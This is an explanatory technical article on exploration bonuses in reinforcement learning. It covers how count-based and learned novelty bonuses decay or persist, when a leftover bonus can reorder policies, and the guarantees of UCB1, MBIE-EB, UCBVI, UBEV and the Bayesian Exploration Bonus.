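# Exploration bonuses that decay with visits and learned novelty bonuses that persist

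## What an exploration bonus is and when it stops distorting the task

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. An exploration bonus is an extra reward, added to the task reward, for visiting unfamiliar states or trying unfamiliar actions. Researchers use one when the task reward alone gives the agent too little to learn from. Some bonuses depend on a count of visits and shrink at a known rate as the count rises. Others come from neural networks that learn alongside the agent, and these bonuses may stay high, fade unevenly or rise again. Because the agent optimises the sum of the task reward and the bonus, a bonus that helps early in training can, if it persists, leave the trained agent pursuing the bonus at the expense of the task.

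### States, policies and return

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state (a square in a maze, say), chooses an action, receives a number as its reward, and moves to a next state whose probabilities depend only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule that maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each action. The goal, as Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, set it out, is to find the policy with the highest expected return. In a task that never ends, the return is a discounted sum of rewards:

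G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less and the sum stays finite. A reward of 1 at every step gives a return of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99. In episodic tasks, which end and restart, the return may be an undiscounted sum. The value of a policy is its expected return, and an optimal policy has an expected return at least as high as any other policy's.

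At the outset the agent knows nothing about where reward lies. If the task reward is sparse, meaning that only a few rarely reached states pay anything, random behaviour may never find it. A lock that opens after twenty correct choices between two buttons yields to random pressing about once in a million attempts, and the first nineteen correct presses earn nothing. Bonuses give the agent something to follow in the meantime:

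total reward = task reward + β × bonus

The bonus weight β (also written α, ξ, η or λ) is hard to set in advance. In *PC-MLP* (2021), a weight of 1 was too weak for Mountain Car, a sparse-reward test in which a car must get up a hill. The agent stayed near its starting states, probably because the penalty for running the motor outweighed the bonus. On tasks with frequent reward, a weight of 0.1 worked better than no bonus, but a weight of 1 made the agent explore too much to do the task well.

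### A stand-in for learning

The designer usually wants the agent to learn enough about its environment to do the task well, and rewards unfamiliarity as a convenient, measurable proxy for how much remains to learn. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) connects visit counts to information gain, the amount by which an observation changes a model's beliefs. It argues that a bonus proportional to 1/√n, where n is the visit count, produces behaviour at least as exploratory as an information-gain bonus would. This gives the proxy some theoretical support, but it sets only a lower limit on exploration, so the agent could still do a great deal of exploring that teaches it nothing.

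Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, built an example of this. A machine has an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At startup the agent makes a permanent choice between two modes, inspection and play. Only inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, but it then leaves a display switched off. Play keeps the display running, with digits and colours that follow a rule the agent already knows. The running display produces more varied observations, so each one has a lower count and earns a higher bonus. Viteri and colleagues prove that, for a standard count bonus and any scoring period of 64 steps or more, every policy with the highest expected bonus skips the inspection.

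Their result shows that collecting the most bonus and learning the most are different goals. It concerns perfect maximisers of the bonus in an environment designed to expose the gap, so it doesn't measure how often the problem affects trained agents. The same analysis also shows that the count bonus averages zero over an unlimited run for every policy, so by that measure it doesn't favour any policy over another.

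### How far a leftover bonus can reorder policies

Adding a bonus changes the problem the agent solves. In *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) describe the resulting values as biased relative to the original task, and warn that a lasting bonus may pull the trained policy away from the optimum. Whether it does depends on the size of the bonus.

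Suppose that the bonus, for every state and action, stays between b_min and b_max for ever. Take two policies, A and B, where A is better at the task by an amount Δ in value. B can collect at most b_max on every step, a discounted total of b_max/(1 − γ). A collects at least b_min/(1 − γ). The bonus can therefore lift B relative to A by no more than the difference between these totals, times β, and B overtakes A only if

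β(b_max − b_min)/(1 − γ) > Δ.

The condition is necessary but often far from sufficient, since B would have to receive the highest bonus on every step while A received the lowest. It depends on the spread of the bonus across states, not on its level.

The spread needed to make a reversal possible depends on when the task gives reward. If A earns δ more than B on every step, then Δ = δ/(1 − γ), the discount cancels, and the weighted spread has to exceed δ. A much smaller spread is enough when the task has a single distant reward. A small leftover bonus can therefore do the most harm in sparse tasks, where designers most want a bonus. With γ = 0.99, for example, a reward of 1 that lies 200 steps away is worth about 0.13 now, so a lasting spread of 0.0014 a step in the weighted bonus makes a reversal possible.

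Some researchers treat any leftover bonus as enough to spoil the final policy. In *BeBold*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) use the term "asymptotic inconsistency" for a bonus that does not go to zero as visits go to infinity. They were criticising bonuses equal to the change in a learned representation from one state to the next, which the agent still receives whenever it opens a door or picks up a key. They correctly conclude in one place that the final policy need not maximise task reward, but in another they overstate this by writing that it does not. A leftover bonus below the bound changes nothing, and even a large one can be harmless if it happens to favour the same behaviour as the task. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) proves one such case, for an idealised task of reproducing a dictated sequence in which getting more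 symbols right can only add further bonus terms. Any nonnegative bonus computed from the observations so far then leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever its weight, although the proof also needs γ to be high enough when the task reward is sparse.

A leftover bonus that is the same in every state does not distort a task that never ends. If every step adds a weighted bonus of e, every policy's value rises by e/(1 − γ) and their ranking does not change.

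A leftover bonus that is the same in every state can still distort the task when episodes vary in length, because the bonus stops when the episode ends and so rewards the agent for prolonging it. Suppose an agent is at an exit that gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, the leftover bonus is e per step, and γ = 0.99. Leaving now is worth 1, while waiting one step and then leaving is worth e + 0.99. If e is above 0.01, waiting is better, and the same is true at every later step, so the agent never leaves. If all episodes have the same fixed length, the agent gains nothing by waiting, and the uniform bonus is harmless.

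### Two states, two bonuses

Suppose an agent is in one of two states at each step and can move freely between them. The task state gives a task reward of 0.1 per step, and the agent has visited it so often that its bonus is effectively zero. The distracting state gives only a bonus. Let β = 1 and γ = 0.99. Counting only task reward, staying in the task state forever is worth 10 and staying in the distracting state forever is worth 0.

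Suppose first that the distracting state gives a constant bonus of 0.15 per step. Staying there is then worth 15 in total reward, compared with 10 for doing the task, and further experience doesn't change this. The agent stays in the distracting state forever and forgoes 0.1 of task reward on every step. A constant bonus of 0.08 would also be permanent, but staying would be worth only 8, so the bonus would not keep the agent there.

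Now suppose the bonus for the nth visit to the distracting state is 1/√n. The first visit earns 1, the twenty-fifth 0.2, and the hundredth 0.1, which equals the reward in the task state. The next visit would earn only 0.0995, so the agent moves to the task state and has no reason to return. Over the hundred steps of the detour, the agent gives up 10 units of task reward, at 0.1 per step, and this loss happens only once.

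If the bonus has weight β and the task state gives a reward of r per step, the agent leaves the distracting state after (β/r)² visits and loses β²/r in task reward. Doubling the weight makes the detour four times as long. With β = 1, reducing r from 0.1 to 0.01 lengthens the detour to 10,000 visits and raises the loss to 100 units. Each additional distracting state causes the same loss. An agent with a decaying bonus does eventually return to the task, but this can take a long time in an environment with many states and a small task reward.

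Whitney, Bloesch and colleagues (2021), in *Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, observed this kind of delay in a 40-by-40 grid with one goal. They gave their learners 20 initial episodes from a skilled policy, enough to locate the goal. A standard learner without a bonus quickly settled on the best route, while the same type of learner with a count-based bonus kept exploring. Whitney and colleagues describe a bias that lasts as long as the bonus is above zero. That is correct for the agent's value estimates, but its choice of policy goes wrong only while the spread is large enough to reorder the options.

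### Three claims that come apart

A bonus is asymptotically unbiased if its effect on how policies rank goes to zero as experience grows. By the bound above, this holds if the weighted spread of the bonus over all states and actions shrinks towards zero. Requiring exactly zero would be too strict because, as *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* (2023) points out, a bonus of β/√n vanishes only at an infinite count.

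The claim that an exploration bonus stops distorting the task often combines three statements, namely that the bonus goes to zero, that the agent's policy becomes optimal for the task, and that the agent loses little task reward along the way. *Composable Planning with Attributes* (2018) infers the second from the first, stating that because the count bonus decays to zero in a finite environment, the agent still finds a policy that optimises the original problem in the long run. The decay does return the objective to the original one, but it does not guarantee that the agent finds the optimum.

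A bonus can vanish and still leave a bad policy behind. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* also describes a bonus of 1 for the first visit to a state and nothing afterwards. Suppose one state gives a reward of 0.1 on every visit, and another gives 1 on a random fifth of visits, an average of 0.2. The first visit to the better state has a four in five chance of yielding nothing beyond the bonus. If that happens, an agent that then acts on its estimates never returns, and it stays with the worse state even though no bonus remains. A policy can also become optimal while a bonus remains. In the earlier two-state example, the policy becomes optimal after a hundred visits, but the bonus for the distracting state stays at 0.0995 forever because the agent no longer goes there and the visit count stops rising.

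Caron and colleagues prove that an information-gain bonus goes to zero, and that a policy's value under the task reward plus the bonus converges to its value under the task reward alone. They assume that the next state is an unknown function of the current state and action plus standard random noise, and that the agent's beliefs converge to the truth as it collects data. The bonus therefore stops distorting the objective in the limit, but the learning algorithm must still gather the data and find the best policy once the values are right.

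Learned values also lag behind the bonus, so an agent may pursue it for a while after it has disappeared. *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* (2020) notes that a bonus reflects what was informative at one moment of training but persists in the agent's value estimates afterwards. Whitney and colleagues found a similar problem in agents that learn from stored experience, where old transitions keep the bonus they had when they were collected.

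Theorists measure the reward lost during learning in two main ways. Regret is the total shortfall from the optimal policy over all episodes so far. A PAC guarantee ("probably approximately correct") limits, with high probability, how many episodes fall short by more than a chosen tolerance ε. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, prove that a good result on one measure does not guarantee a good result on the other, and that neither guarantees convergence to an optimal policy. For example, an agent that makes the worst possible mistake in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on has made only 100 such mistakes by episode 10,000. Its average loss shrinks towards zero, but it never stops making mistakes. Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, gives clinical trials as a setting where a low average loss is little reassurance, because the mistakes affect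 patients.

A PAC guarantee has the opposite gap, because an algorithm can satisfy it while falling short of optimal by ε/2 in every episode forever. *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes* (Strehl and Littman, 2008) gives a guarantee of this type for a count bonus (the next section covers the proofs). Its algorithm uses only the first m tries of each action in each state, so its model stops improving at a level good enough for the chosen ε. The guarantee also measures the agent's performance from its current state, so an early mistake that shuts the agent out of the best part of the environment does not keep counting against it.

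Dann and colleagues then define a stronger standard, uniform-PAC, which requires that, with high probability, the number of episodes that fall short of optimal by more than ε is bounded for every ε at once. An algorithm that meets this standard at the rates they consider will, with high probability, converge to an optimal policy and have low regret. They also found that the algorithms then in use, including Strehl and Littman's, did not meet it. Some stop improving once they reach their error tolerance, and others use a bonus with a term that keeps growing with total experience, so the agent keeps returning to every action in every state forever.

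## Bonuses with proven decay: UCB and MBIE-EB

The growing term in those bonuses comes from a statistical margin of error. An agent that has tried an action only a few times has a rough estimate of its reward, and probability theory gives a bound on how far off that estimate is likely to be. The agent adds this bound to the estimate as a bonus, which shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the visit count. Theorists can also use the bound to prove how much reward the agent will lose while exploring.

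### From a margin of error to a bonus

Suppose an action pays random rewards between 0 and 1, and the agent has averaged n independent samples. Hoeffding's inequality puts a ceiling on the probability that this average exceeds the true mean by c or more:

probability ≤ exp(−2nc²)

The same ceiling applies to falling short of the true mean by c or more. Setting it equal to a small probability p and solving for c gives the margin:

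c = √(ln(1/p) / (2n))

With p = 0.025, the margin is 0.136 after 100 samples and 0.068 after 400, so halving it takes four times as much data. The margin depends much less on p, which enters through a logarithm. Making p a thousand times smaller widens the margin by only about 70%.

The average plus the margin is at least as high as the true mean, except with probability p. Strehl and Littman explain why an agent should choose the action with the highest total. If its margin is narrow, the action is close to the best available, and if the margin is wide, the action may be poor, but trying it narrows the margin. Researchers call this optimism in the face of uncertainty. It guards against the failure described earlier, in which an agent that trusts its averages abandons the better option after one unlucky try.

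### UCB1

The simplest setting for this idea is the multi-armed bandit, a task with one state and several actions. The actions are called arms, after the levers of slot machines, and each has its own unknown mean reward. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, introduced an algorithm for it called UCB1, where UCB stands for upper confidence bound. The agent tries every arm once. After that, at each step t, it picks the arm with the highest value of

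average reward + √(2 ln t / n)

where n is the number of times it has pulled that arm. The bonus is the Hoeffding margin with p = 1/t⁴. The agent relies on these margins at every step of an unlimited run, so with a fixed p they would fail again and again. Shrinking p as t grows keeps the expected number of failures finite.

The proof asks what has to happen for the agent to pull a worse arm whose mean is Δ below the best. At least one of these conditions must hold:

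- The best arm's average is below its true mean by more than its margin.
- The worse arm's average is above its true mean by more than its margin.
- The worse arm's margin is more than Δ/2.

Once the agent has pulled the worse arm 8 ln T/Δ² times, where T is the length of the run, its margin is no more than Δ/2. Any further pull then requires one of the averages to miss by more than its margin. Auer and colleagues add up the probabilities of such misses over all steps and all possible counts, and the total comes to at most π²/3. The expected number of pulls of the worse arm is therefore at most

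8 ln T/Δ² + 1 + π²/3.

Each of those pulls adds Δ to the regret, so the regret grows only logarithmically with the number of steps. Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that no algorithm can achieve slower growth in general, although the constant 8 can be improved.

Auer and colleagues also tested UCB1-TUNED, which uses an estimate of each arm's variance in place of the worst case. Its bonus is at most about a third of UCB1's. In simulations on seven bandits with two or ten arms, averaged over 100 runs of 100,000 pulls each, it did substantially better than UCB1 in nearly every case. Auer and colleagues could not prove a regret bound for it.

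### The bonus of a worse arm settles at its gap

UCB1's bonus has ln t in the numerator and n in the denominator. If the agent doesn't pull an arm, n stays fixed while ln t keeps rising, so the bonus slowly increases until the arm's total is again the highest. The agent then pulls the arm, n goes up by one, and the bonus drops. This keeps the totals of all the arms close together.

Suppose there are two arms, and take the averages as exact. Equal totals mean that

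bonus of worse arm = Δ + bonus of best arm.

The best arm receives nearly all the pulls, so its bonus goes to zero. The worse arm's bonus therefore falls towards Δ rather than zero. For a gap of 0.2, solving this equation with the constraint that the pulls add up to t gives the following figures.

| | After 10,000 steps | After 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Pulls of the worse arm | 310 | 656 |
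| Share of all pulls | 3.1% | 0.07% |
| Bonus of the worse arm | 0.244 | 0.205 |
| Bonus of the best arm | 0.044 | 0.005 |
| Reward lost so far | 62 | 131 |
| Auer and colleagues' limit on pulls | 1,846 | 2,767 |

Between the two columns, the agent pulls the worse arm 346 more times in 990,000 steps, or about once every 2,900 steps. The bonus still distorts the comparison between the arms by exactly enough to produce a tie, but its effect on average reward goes to zero. The total loss keeps growing at a decreasing rate.

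The figures are a good guide to a typical run, even though real averages are noisy. Khamaru and Zhang (2024), in *Inference with the Upper Confidence Bound Algorithm*, proved that the number of pulls of each arm approaches the count given by this kind of balance, for a version of the algorithm that knows the length of the run in advance and uses ln T throughout. Han, Khamaru and Zhang (2024), in *UCB algorithms for multi-armed bandits*, compared the algorithm with its noiseless counterpart and found that, for normally distributed rewards, the ratio of actual to noiseless pulls is close to 1 with high probability.

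The average over many runs is harder to control than the typical run, because a few runs can have far more pulls of a worse arm than the rest. Han and colleagues show that a wide range of bonus sizes gives predictable pull counts in a typical run. For the average to also match the classical logarithmic formula, the bonus must be at least about σ√(2 ln T/n), where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Once its variance estimates settle, UCB1-TUNED has a bonus of about 0.7 times this level. The comparison is loose, because the theory assumes normally distributed rewards and the 2002 simulations used rewards of 0 or 1. Still, good results over 100 runs do not rule out rare runs with very many pulls of a worse arm. The same caution applies to any bonus that a researcher has reduced by hand because it worked better in a few runs.

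### MBIE-EB: planning with the bonus

A bandit has only one state, so the agent can try any arm at any time. In a larger environment, the action the agent knows least about may be many steps away. Strehl and Littman's algorithm, MBIE-EB (model-based interval estimation with exploration bonus), deals with this by building a model of the environment and using it to plan.

The agent keeps a count n(s,a) for each pair of a state s and an action a. It also records the average reward of the pair, R̂(s,a), and the fraction of tries that led to each next state s′, T̂(s′|s,a). It then solves this set of equations for the values Q̃:

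Q̃(s,a) = R̂(s,a) + γ Σ T̂(s′|s,a) max Q̃(s′,a′) + β/√n(s,a)

The sum runs over next states s′, and the maximum over the actions a′ available there. Without the last term, these are the standard equations for the best achievable return in the learned model. Any standard planning method can solve them, such as value iteration, which recalculates every value from the values of the next states until they stop changing. The agent then takes the action with the highest Q̃ in its current state. Actions it has never tried start at 1/(1 − γ), the highest return possible when rewards are between 0 and 1.

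Because the bonus is inside the equation, it raises the value of every state from which the agent can reach the unfamiliar pair. Suppose an agent is at one end of a corridor, five moves from a door it has rarely opened, and opening the door carries a bonus of 2. With γ = 0.9, that bonus adds 0.9⁵ × 2, or about 1.2, to the value of setting off down the corridor, even if the agent has walked along it thousands of times. An agent that compared only the bonuses of its immediate actions would have no reason to go. This kind of planning also helps an agent keep track of distant places it has yet to explore, which will matter in the later discussion of detachment.

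The theorem sets the bonus weight at

β = (1/(1 − γ)) × √(ln(2SAm/δ) / 2)

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, δ the permitted probability of failure, and m a limit on the counts. This is the Hoeffding margin again. The quantity that the agent is estimating is now the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, which can be anywhere between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so the margin has to be wider by that factor. The probability p is δ/(2SAm), small enough that the chance of any margin failing, over all pairs and all counts up to m, is at most δ/2.

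Strehl and Littman also analysed a more elaborate algorithm, MBIE, which plans with the most favourable model consistent with the data. They proved the same guarantee for MBIE and MBIE-EB, up to constants. They suspected that MBIE-EB would learn slightly more slowly but need less computation.

### Why the number of mistakes is limited

Strehl and Littman's Theorem 2 limits the number of steps at which the agent's policy is worse than optimal by more than ε. The proof first shows that if all the margins hold, Q̃ is optimistic, meaning it is at least as high as the true optimal value for every state-action pair. This is true initially because the values start at the highest possible return. Each round of value iteration preserves it because the bonus is large enough to cover any underestimate of the reward and of the next state's value. Planning therefore makes the agent optimistic about whole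 sequences of actions, not only single ones.

Strehl and Littman call a state-action pair known once the agent has tried it m times. They choose m large enough that errors in the learned model on known pairs change the value of any policy by at most ε/4, and that the remaining bonus on these pairs adds at most another ε/4.

There are two possibilities for what the agent's current policy would do over the next H steps, where H is long enough that later rewards are worth at most ε/4. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.4, 47 steps are enough.

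If the policy is unlikely to reach an unknown pair within H steps, the agent stays almost entirely where its model is accurate. Because of optimism, its estimate of its return is at least the true optimum. The estimate is too high by at most ε, since four sources of error contribute at most ε/4 each: the model, the leftover bonus, the rewards after step H, and the small chance of reaching an unknown pair. The policy is therefore within ε of optimal.

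If the policy has a substantial chance of reaching an unknown pair, specifically at least (ε/4)(1 − γ), it may be far from optimal. But this cannot happen indefinitely. Every visit to an unknown pair adds to its count, each pair needs only m visits to become known, and there are only S × A pairs. With high probability, after a number of such steps proportional to

mSAH/(ε(1 − γ)),

apart from a logarithmic factor, no unknown pairs remain.

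So the agent is always either close to optimal or likely to learn something soon. This argument depends on optimism, because without it an agent could settle into a familiar part of the environment with an accurate model of a poor policy and never discover a better one.

### The bonus stops at a floor

The algorithm that Strehl and Littman analysed stops counting visits at m, so the bonus falls from β on the first visit to β/√m on the mth and stays there. This floor is deliberate. A bonus of β/√m on every step forever has a discounted value of β/(√m(1 − γ)), which the proof requires to be at most ε/4, where ε is the chosen tolerance.

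Reaching that floor can take an enormous number of visits. Substituting the formula for β into the requirement gives

m ≥ ln(2SAm/δ) / (2(ε/4)²(1 − γ)⁴).

For example, in an environment with 10 states, 2 actions, γ = 0.9, δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.4, returns can be as high as 10, so the tolerance is 4% of the maximum. The condition becomes m ≥ 500,000 × ln(400m), and the smallest m that satisfies it is about 11 million. The bonus weight β is then about 33, and the floor is 0.01 per step. Visiting all 20 state-action pairs that many times would take at least 222 million steps. This requirement comes from the leftover bonus alone, and the accuracy of the model imposes a separate one.

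m is large mainly because of the fourth power of 1/(1 − γ). Raising γ to 0.99 while keeping the tolerance at 4% of the maximum return increases m to about 1.35 billion, roughly 120 times as many visits per pair.

Once every state-action pair has m visits, the remaining bonus is the same everywhere. Strehl and Littman's setting has no episodes that end, so by the earlier argument a uniform bonus doesn't change the ranking of policies, and any lasting error comes from the model. Before every pair reaches m visits, some pairs have the minimum bonus while others still have larger ones, and the ranking can be wrong.

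### From the theorem to a working agent

Running a 10-state environment for 222 million steps to get a policy within 4% of the maximum would be impractical. With β at 33, the bonus on the first visit is more than three times the highest return the agent could earn. The bonus does not fall below 1, the largest possible reward for a single step, until the agent has visited a state-action pair about 1,100 times. An agent with this bonus would keep exploring actions long after ordinary statistics would have ruled them out.

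Some of this excess comes from the proof. Up to constants and logarithms, the bound in Theorem 2 is S²A/(ε³(1 − γ)⁶) mistakes, or about 3 billion in the example. The best lower bound that Strehl and Littman knew of in 2008, the number of mistakes no algorithm could avoid in the worst case, was SA/(ε(1 − γ)), or 500. The worst-case number for MBIE-EB could lie anywhere between the two, and an easy environment may need far fewer visits than the worst one.

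The count limit m also exists mainly for the proof. Each new piece of data changes the agent's policy, and the analysis can handle only a limited number of changes. Strehl and Littman report that a very large or infinite m worked better in their experiments, if they ignored the amount of computation required. With no limit, a pair's bonus keeps shrinking toward zero as long as the agent keeps visiting it. But the theorem's formula for β contains ln m, so it gives no finite value when m is infinite, and the experimenter has to choose β another way.

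Researchers commonly do so by tuning. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Bounded Optimal Exploration in MDP*, observed that algorithms with this type of guarantee often explore too much and earn little reward for a long time. Earlier papers proposing such algorithms rarely included experiments, or used parameters tuned so that the guarantee no longer applied. Kawaguchi tested MBIE, the more elaborate version, on a standard five-state chain in which the best policy is to move to the far end but small rewards encourage the agent to stay at the start. MBIE did reasonably well only with settings that removed any useful guarantee. With γ = 0.95 and a maximum reward of 1, no return can exceed 20, so a guarantee of being within 20 or more of optimal holds for every policy.

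An experiment with a hand-picked β therefore tests whether it is useful to plan with a bonus that shrinks as 1/√n. Success is evidence that it is, but does not confirm the theorem, and the theorem does not guarantee that the same β will work elsewhere. Kawaguchi's own proposal makes optimism fade as 1/n, one of several faster rates compared in the next section.

A gradually shrinking bonus still has a practical advantage over an all-or-nothing one. R-Max, an earlier algorithm, treats every state-action pair as if it gave the maximum reward until the agent has tried it a fixed number of times. The known worst-case guarantee for MBIE is slightly weaker than R-Max's. On bandit problems, however, R-Max pulls every arm equally often until each has been tried that many times, whereas an agent with confidence margins stops pulling an arm once its upper limit falls below that of another. Strehl and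 Littman point out that this provably takes fewer pulls when the arms differ clearly.

### Limiting mistakes and limiting regret

Strehl and Littman call their form of the PAC guarantee PAC-MDP. It limits the number of bad steps, instead of bad episodes, to a polynomial in S, A, 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/(1 − γ). The guarantee cannot restrict when the bad steps occur, because the agent may take arbitrarily long to reach some part of the environment and will have to learn about it on arrival. The agent also does not have to recognise that its policy has become good enough.

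Azar, Osband and Munos (2017), in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, refined the MBIE-EB bonus to obtain a tighter limit on regret than earlier algorithms had. Their algorithm, UCBVI (upper confidence bound value iteration), is for tasks with episodes of a fixed length H. Like MBIE-EB, it adds a bonus to each pair and plans through the learned model. The simpler of its two versions uses a bonus of

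7HL/√n, with L = ln(5SAT/δ),

where T is the total number of steps. The factor H is there because the value of the next state could be anything from 0 to H.

The refined version replaces this worst case with the variance of the estimated values of the next states. If an action always leads to the same state, the variance is zero and the main part of the bonus disappears, leaving correction terms that shrink as data accumulates. Azar and colleagues prove that, for large T and ignoring logarithms, the simpler version has regret of order H√(SAT) and the refined version √(HSAT). The second result matches the best worst-case regret any algorithm can achieve, provided that T is at least H³S³A and SA is at least H.

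For 10 states, 2 actions and episodes of 10 steps, that means at least 2 million steps. The constants are again much larger than a practical agent would use. At T = 2 million and δ = 0.1, the simpler version's bonus exceeds 10, the highest possible return from an episode, until a pair has had about 22,000 visits. The algorithm caps its value estimates at H, so the agent can't use the bonus to distinguish between pairs with fewer visits than that.

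Guarantees on mistakes and guarantees on regret can conflict. Dann and colleagues prove that no algorithm can satisfy both of these conditions on all two-armed bandits:

- Its expected regret grows more slowly than the number of steps.
- For some small ε, the number of its mistakes has a finite PAC limit.

Suppose that the second arm is slightly worse than the first, and that the algorithm usually pulls it no more than F times. If the second arm were instead slightly better, there would still be a nonzero chance that its first F rewards look the same as before. The algorithm would then abandon the better arm and lose a little on every later step, so its expected regret would grow in proportion to the number of steps. Avoiding this requires pulling every arm infinitely often, as UCB1 does. UCB1's regret guarantee therefore depends on its occasional returns to a worse arm, which are caused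 by the ln t in its bonus.

A PAC guarantee also implies only a weak bound on regret. Suppose it allows 1/ε² bad episodes, each with a loss of at most 1. Every other episode may fall short by ε, so the total loss over K episodes could reach 1/ε² + εK. This is smallest when ε is about K^(−1/3), which gives a loss of order K^(2/3). For a million episodes, that is about 10,000, while a good regret guarantee would give a loss of order √K, or 1,000.

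Uniform-PAC, the stronger standard that Dann and colleagues proposed, closes this gap because it limits how many episodes can fall short by more than ε, for every ε at once. If that limit is 1/ε², the kth worst episode falls short by at most 1/√k, and the total loss over K episodes is at most 2√K, which is the better rate.

To meet this standard, Dann and colleagues had to change the bonus. Removing MBIE's count limit would not have been enough, because its margins are designed to hold for a finite number of updates and would eventually fail. UCBVI's bonus would not do either, because of its growing ln T term. Their algorithm, UBEV, uses the margin

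√((2 ln ln n + ln(18SAH/δ)) / n)

scaled by the number of steps left in the episode. The ln ln n term comes from the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far an average strays from the true mean over an unlimited run. It grows extremely slowly, from 2.2 at 10,000 visits to 2.6 at a million. The margin depends on the pair's own count and not on total experience, so if the agent leaves a pair alone, its margin stays where it is. The agent can then drop a poor action for good.

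With probability up to δ, the margins fail, and the agent may then permanently drop a good action and settle on a worse policy. The result on two-armed bandits shows that no uniform-PAC algorithm can rule this out, so the regret guarantees of these algorithms hold with high probability but not in expectation. A designer who uses a decaying bonus has to choose between an agent that occasionally rechecks inferior actions forever and one that eventually stops, with a small chance of stopping too soon.

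Dann and colleagues also compared the algorithms on randomly generated environments with 3 actions, episodes of 10 steps, and 5, 50 or 200 states, using only parameter values allowed by each algorithm's guarantee. UBEV learned much faster than the simpler version of UCBVI. The two differ essentially only in the logarithmic term of the bonus, so a factor that theorists usually ignore can noticeably affect how long an agent explores.

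## How fast a count bonus should shrink

The bonuses with guarantees in the previous section all shrink as 1/√n, apart from logarithms. With a 1/n bonus, the agent would return to its task much sooner. In the earlier example of a distracting state beside a task with a reward of 0.1 per step, the 1/√n bonus kept the agent away from the task for 100 visits, so it missed 10 units of reward. A 1/n bonus falls to 0.1 after 10 visits, so the agent misses 1 unit. If the task reward is only 0.01 per step, the agent is distracted for 100 visits with the 1/n bonus and 10,000 with the 1/√n bonus. But with a bonus that shrinks this fast, the agent may give up on a good action after some bad luck and never try it again.

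### An unlucky run of 25 tries

Suppose an agent knows that one action always gives a reward of 0.5. A second action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing, so it is better on average, but the agent has to discover this. The agent picks the action with the higher total of average observed reward plus bonus, and the known action gets no bonus. After 25 tries of the second action, the standard error of its average (the typical size of a chance error) is about 0.1. Suppose the average is two standard errors too low, at 0.40.

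A bonus of 1/√25 = 0.2 brings the total to 0.60, so the agent keeps trying the action and its average can recover. A bonus of 1/25 = 0.04 brings the total to only 0.44, so the agent switches to the known action. The count then stays at 25, so neither the average nor the bonus changes, and the agent loses 0.1 per step forever.

| Tries of the second action | Standard error | 1/√n bonus | 1/n bonus |
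|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.245 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 25 | 0.098 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 400 | 0.024 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

The 1/√n bonus equals about two standard errors at every count, while the 1/n bonus shrinks from one standard error after 4 tries to a fiftieth of one after 10,000.

This kind of mistake can be common. With the 1/n bonus, the agent drops the better action once that action's failures outnumber its successes by three. The probability that this ever happens is (0.4/0.6)³, or about 30%. With the 1/√n bonus, the agent drops the better action in about 2% of runs.

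A larger bonus weight helps, but how large it must be depends on the gap between the actions. With a bonus of 5/n, the agent abandons the second action when its failures outnumber its successes by 11, which happens in about 1% of runs. If the second action gives a reward with probability 0.51 instead of 0.6, the same agent abandons it in 64% of runs, although it then loses only 0.01 per step. A 1/√n bonus with a fixed weight can also fail, because an agent that keeps checking will sometimes see errors larger than any fixed number of standard errors. The logarithms in the theoretical bonuses allow for this.

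### The Bayesian Exploration Bonus

Kolter and Ng (2009), in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*, proposed a 1/n bonus and proved a guarantee for it under a different standard of good behaviour. Their agent starts with a prior, which expresses its beliefs about how the environment works as imaginary counts of each transition. It adds each transition it observes to these counts, and gives each possible next state a probability equal to its share of the total. The agent already knows the rewards, which lie between 0 and 1, and maximises their undiscounted sum over the next H steps.

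The Bayes-optimal policy is the one with the highest expected reward, averaged over all the environments that the agent considers possible. It values an action both for its reward and for what the agent will learn from it in time to use. Computing this policy is usually infeasible, because the planner has to consider every set of beliefs that the agent might come to hold. Kolter and Ng's algorithm, the Bayesian Exploration Bonus (BEB), instead keeps the beliefs fixed while planning and adds to the reward for each state-action pair a bonus of

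β/(1 + n),

where n includes the imaginary counts from the prior.

The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that BEB can use the faster rate because it targets the Bayes-optimal policy. Under that policy, another observation matters only for how much it could change the agent's beliefs, and that change shrinks as 1/n. If an outcome has occurred 12 times in 24 tries, one more occurrence moves its predicted probability from 0.50 to 0.52. After 1,200 occurrences in 2,400 tries, one more moves it by only 0.0002. Between those two counts, the standard error falls much more slowly, from 0.1 to 0.01. BEB's bonus can shrink faster than a 1/√n bonus because it only has to cover what the agent expects to gain by learning more, rather than the full distance between the agent's estimate and the truth.

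Kolter and Ng's first theorem sets β = 2H² and stops updating the beliefs about a pair once its count exceeds 4H³/ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's policy is then within ε of Bayes-optimal on all but a number of steps of order

(SAH⁶/ε²) × ln(SA/δ).

The comparable bound for methods that aim at the true optimum was S²AH⁶/ε³, apart from logarithms.

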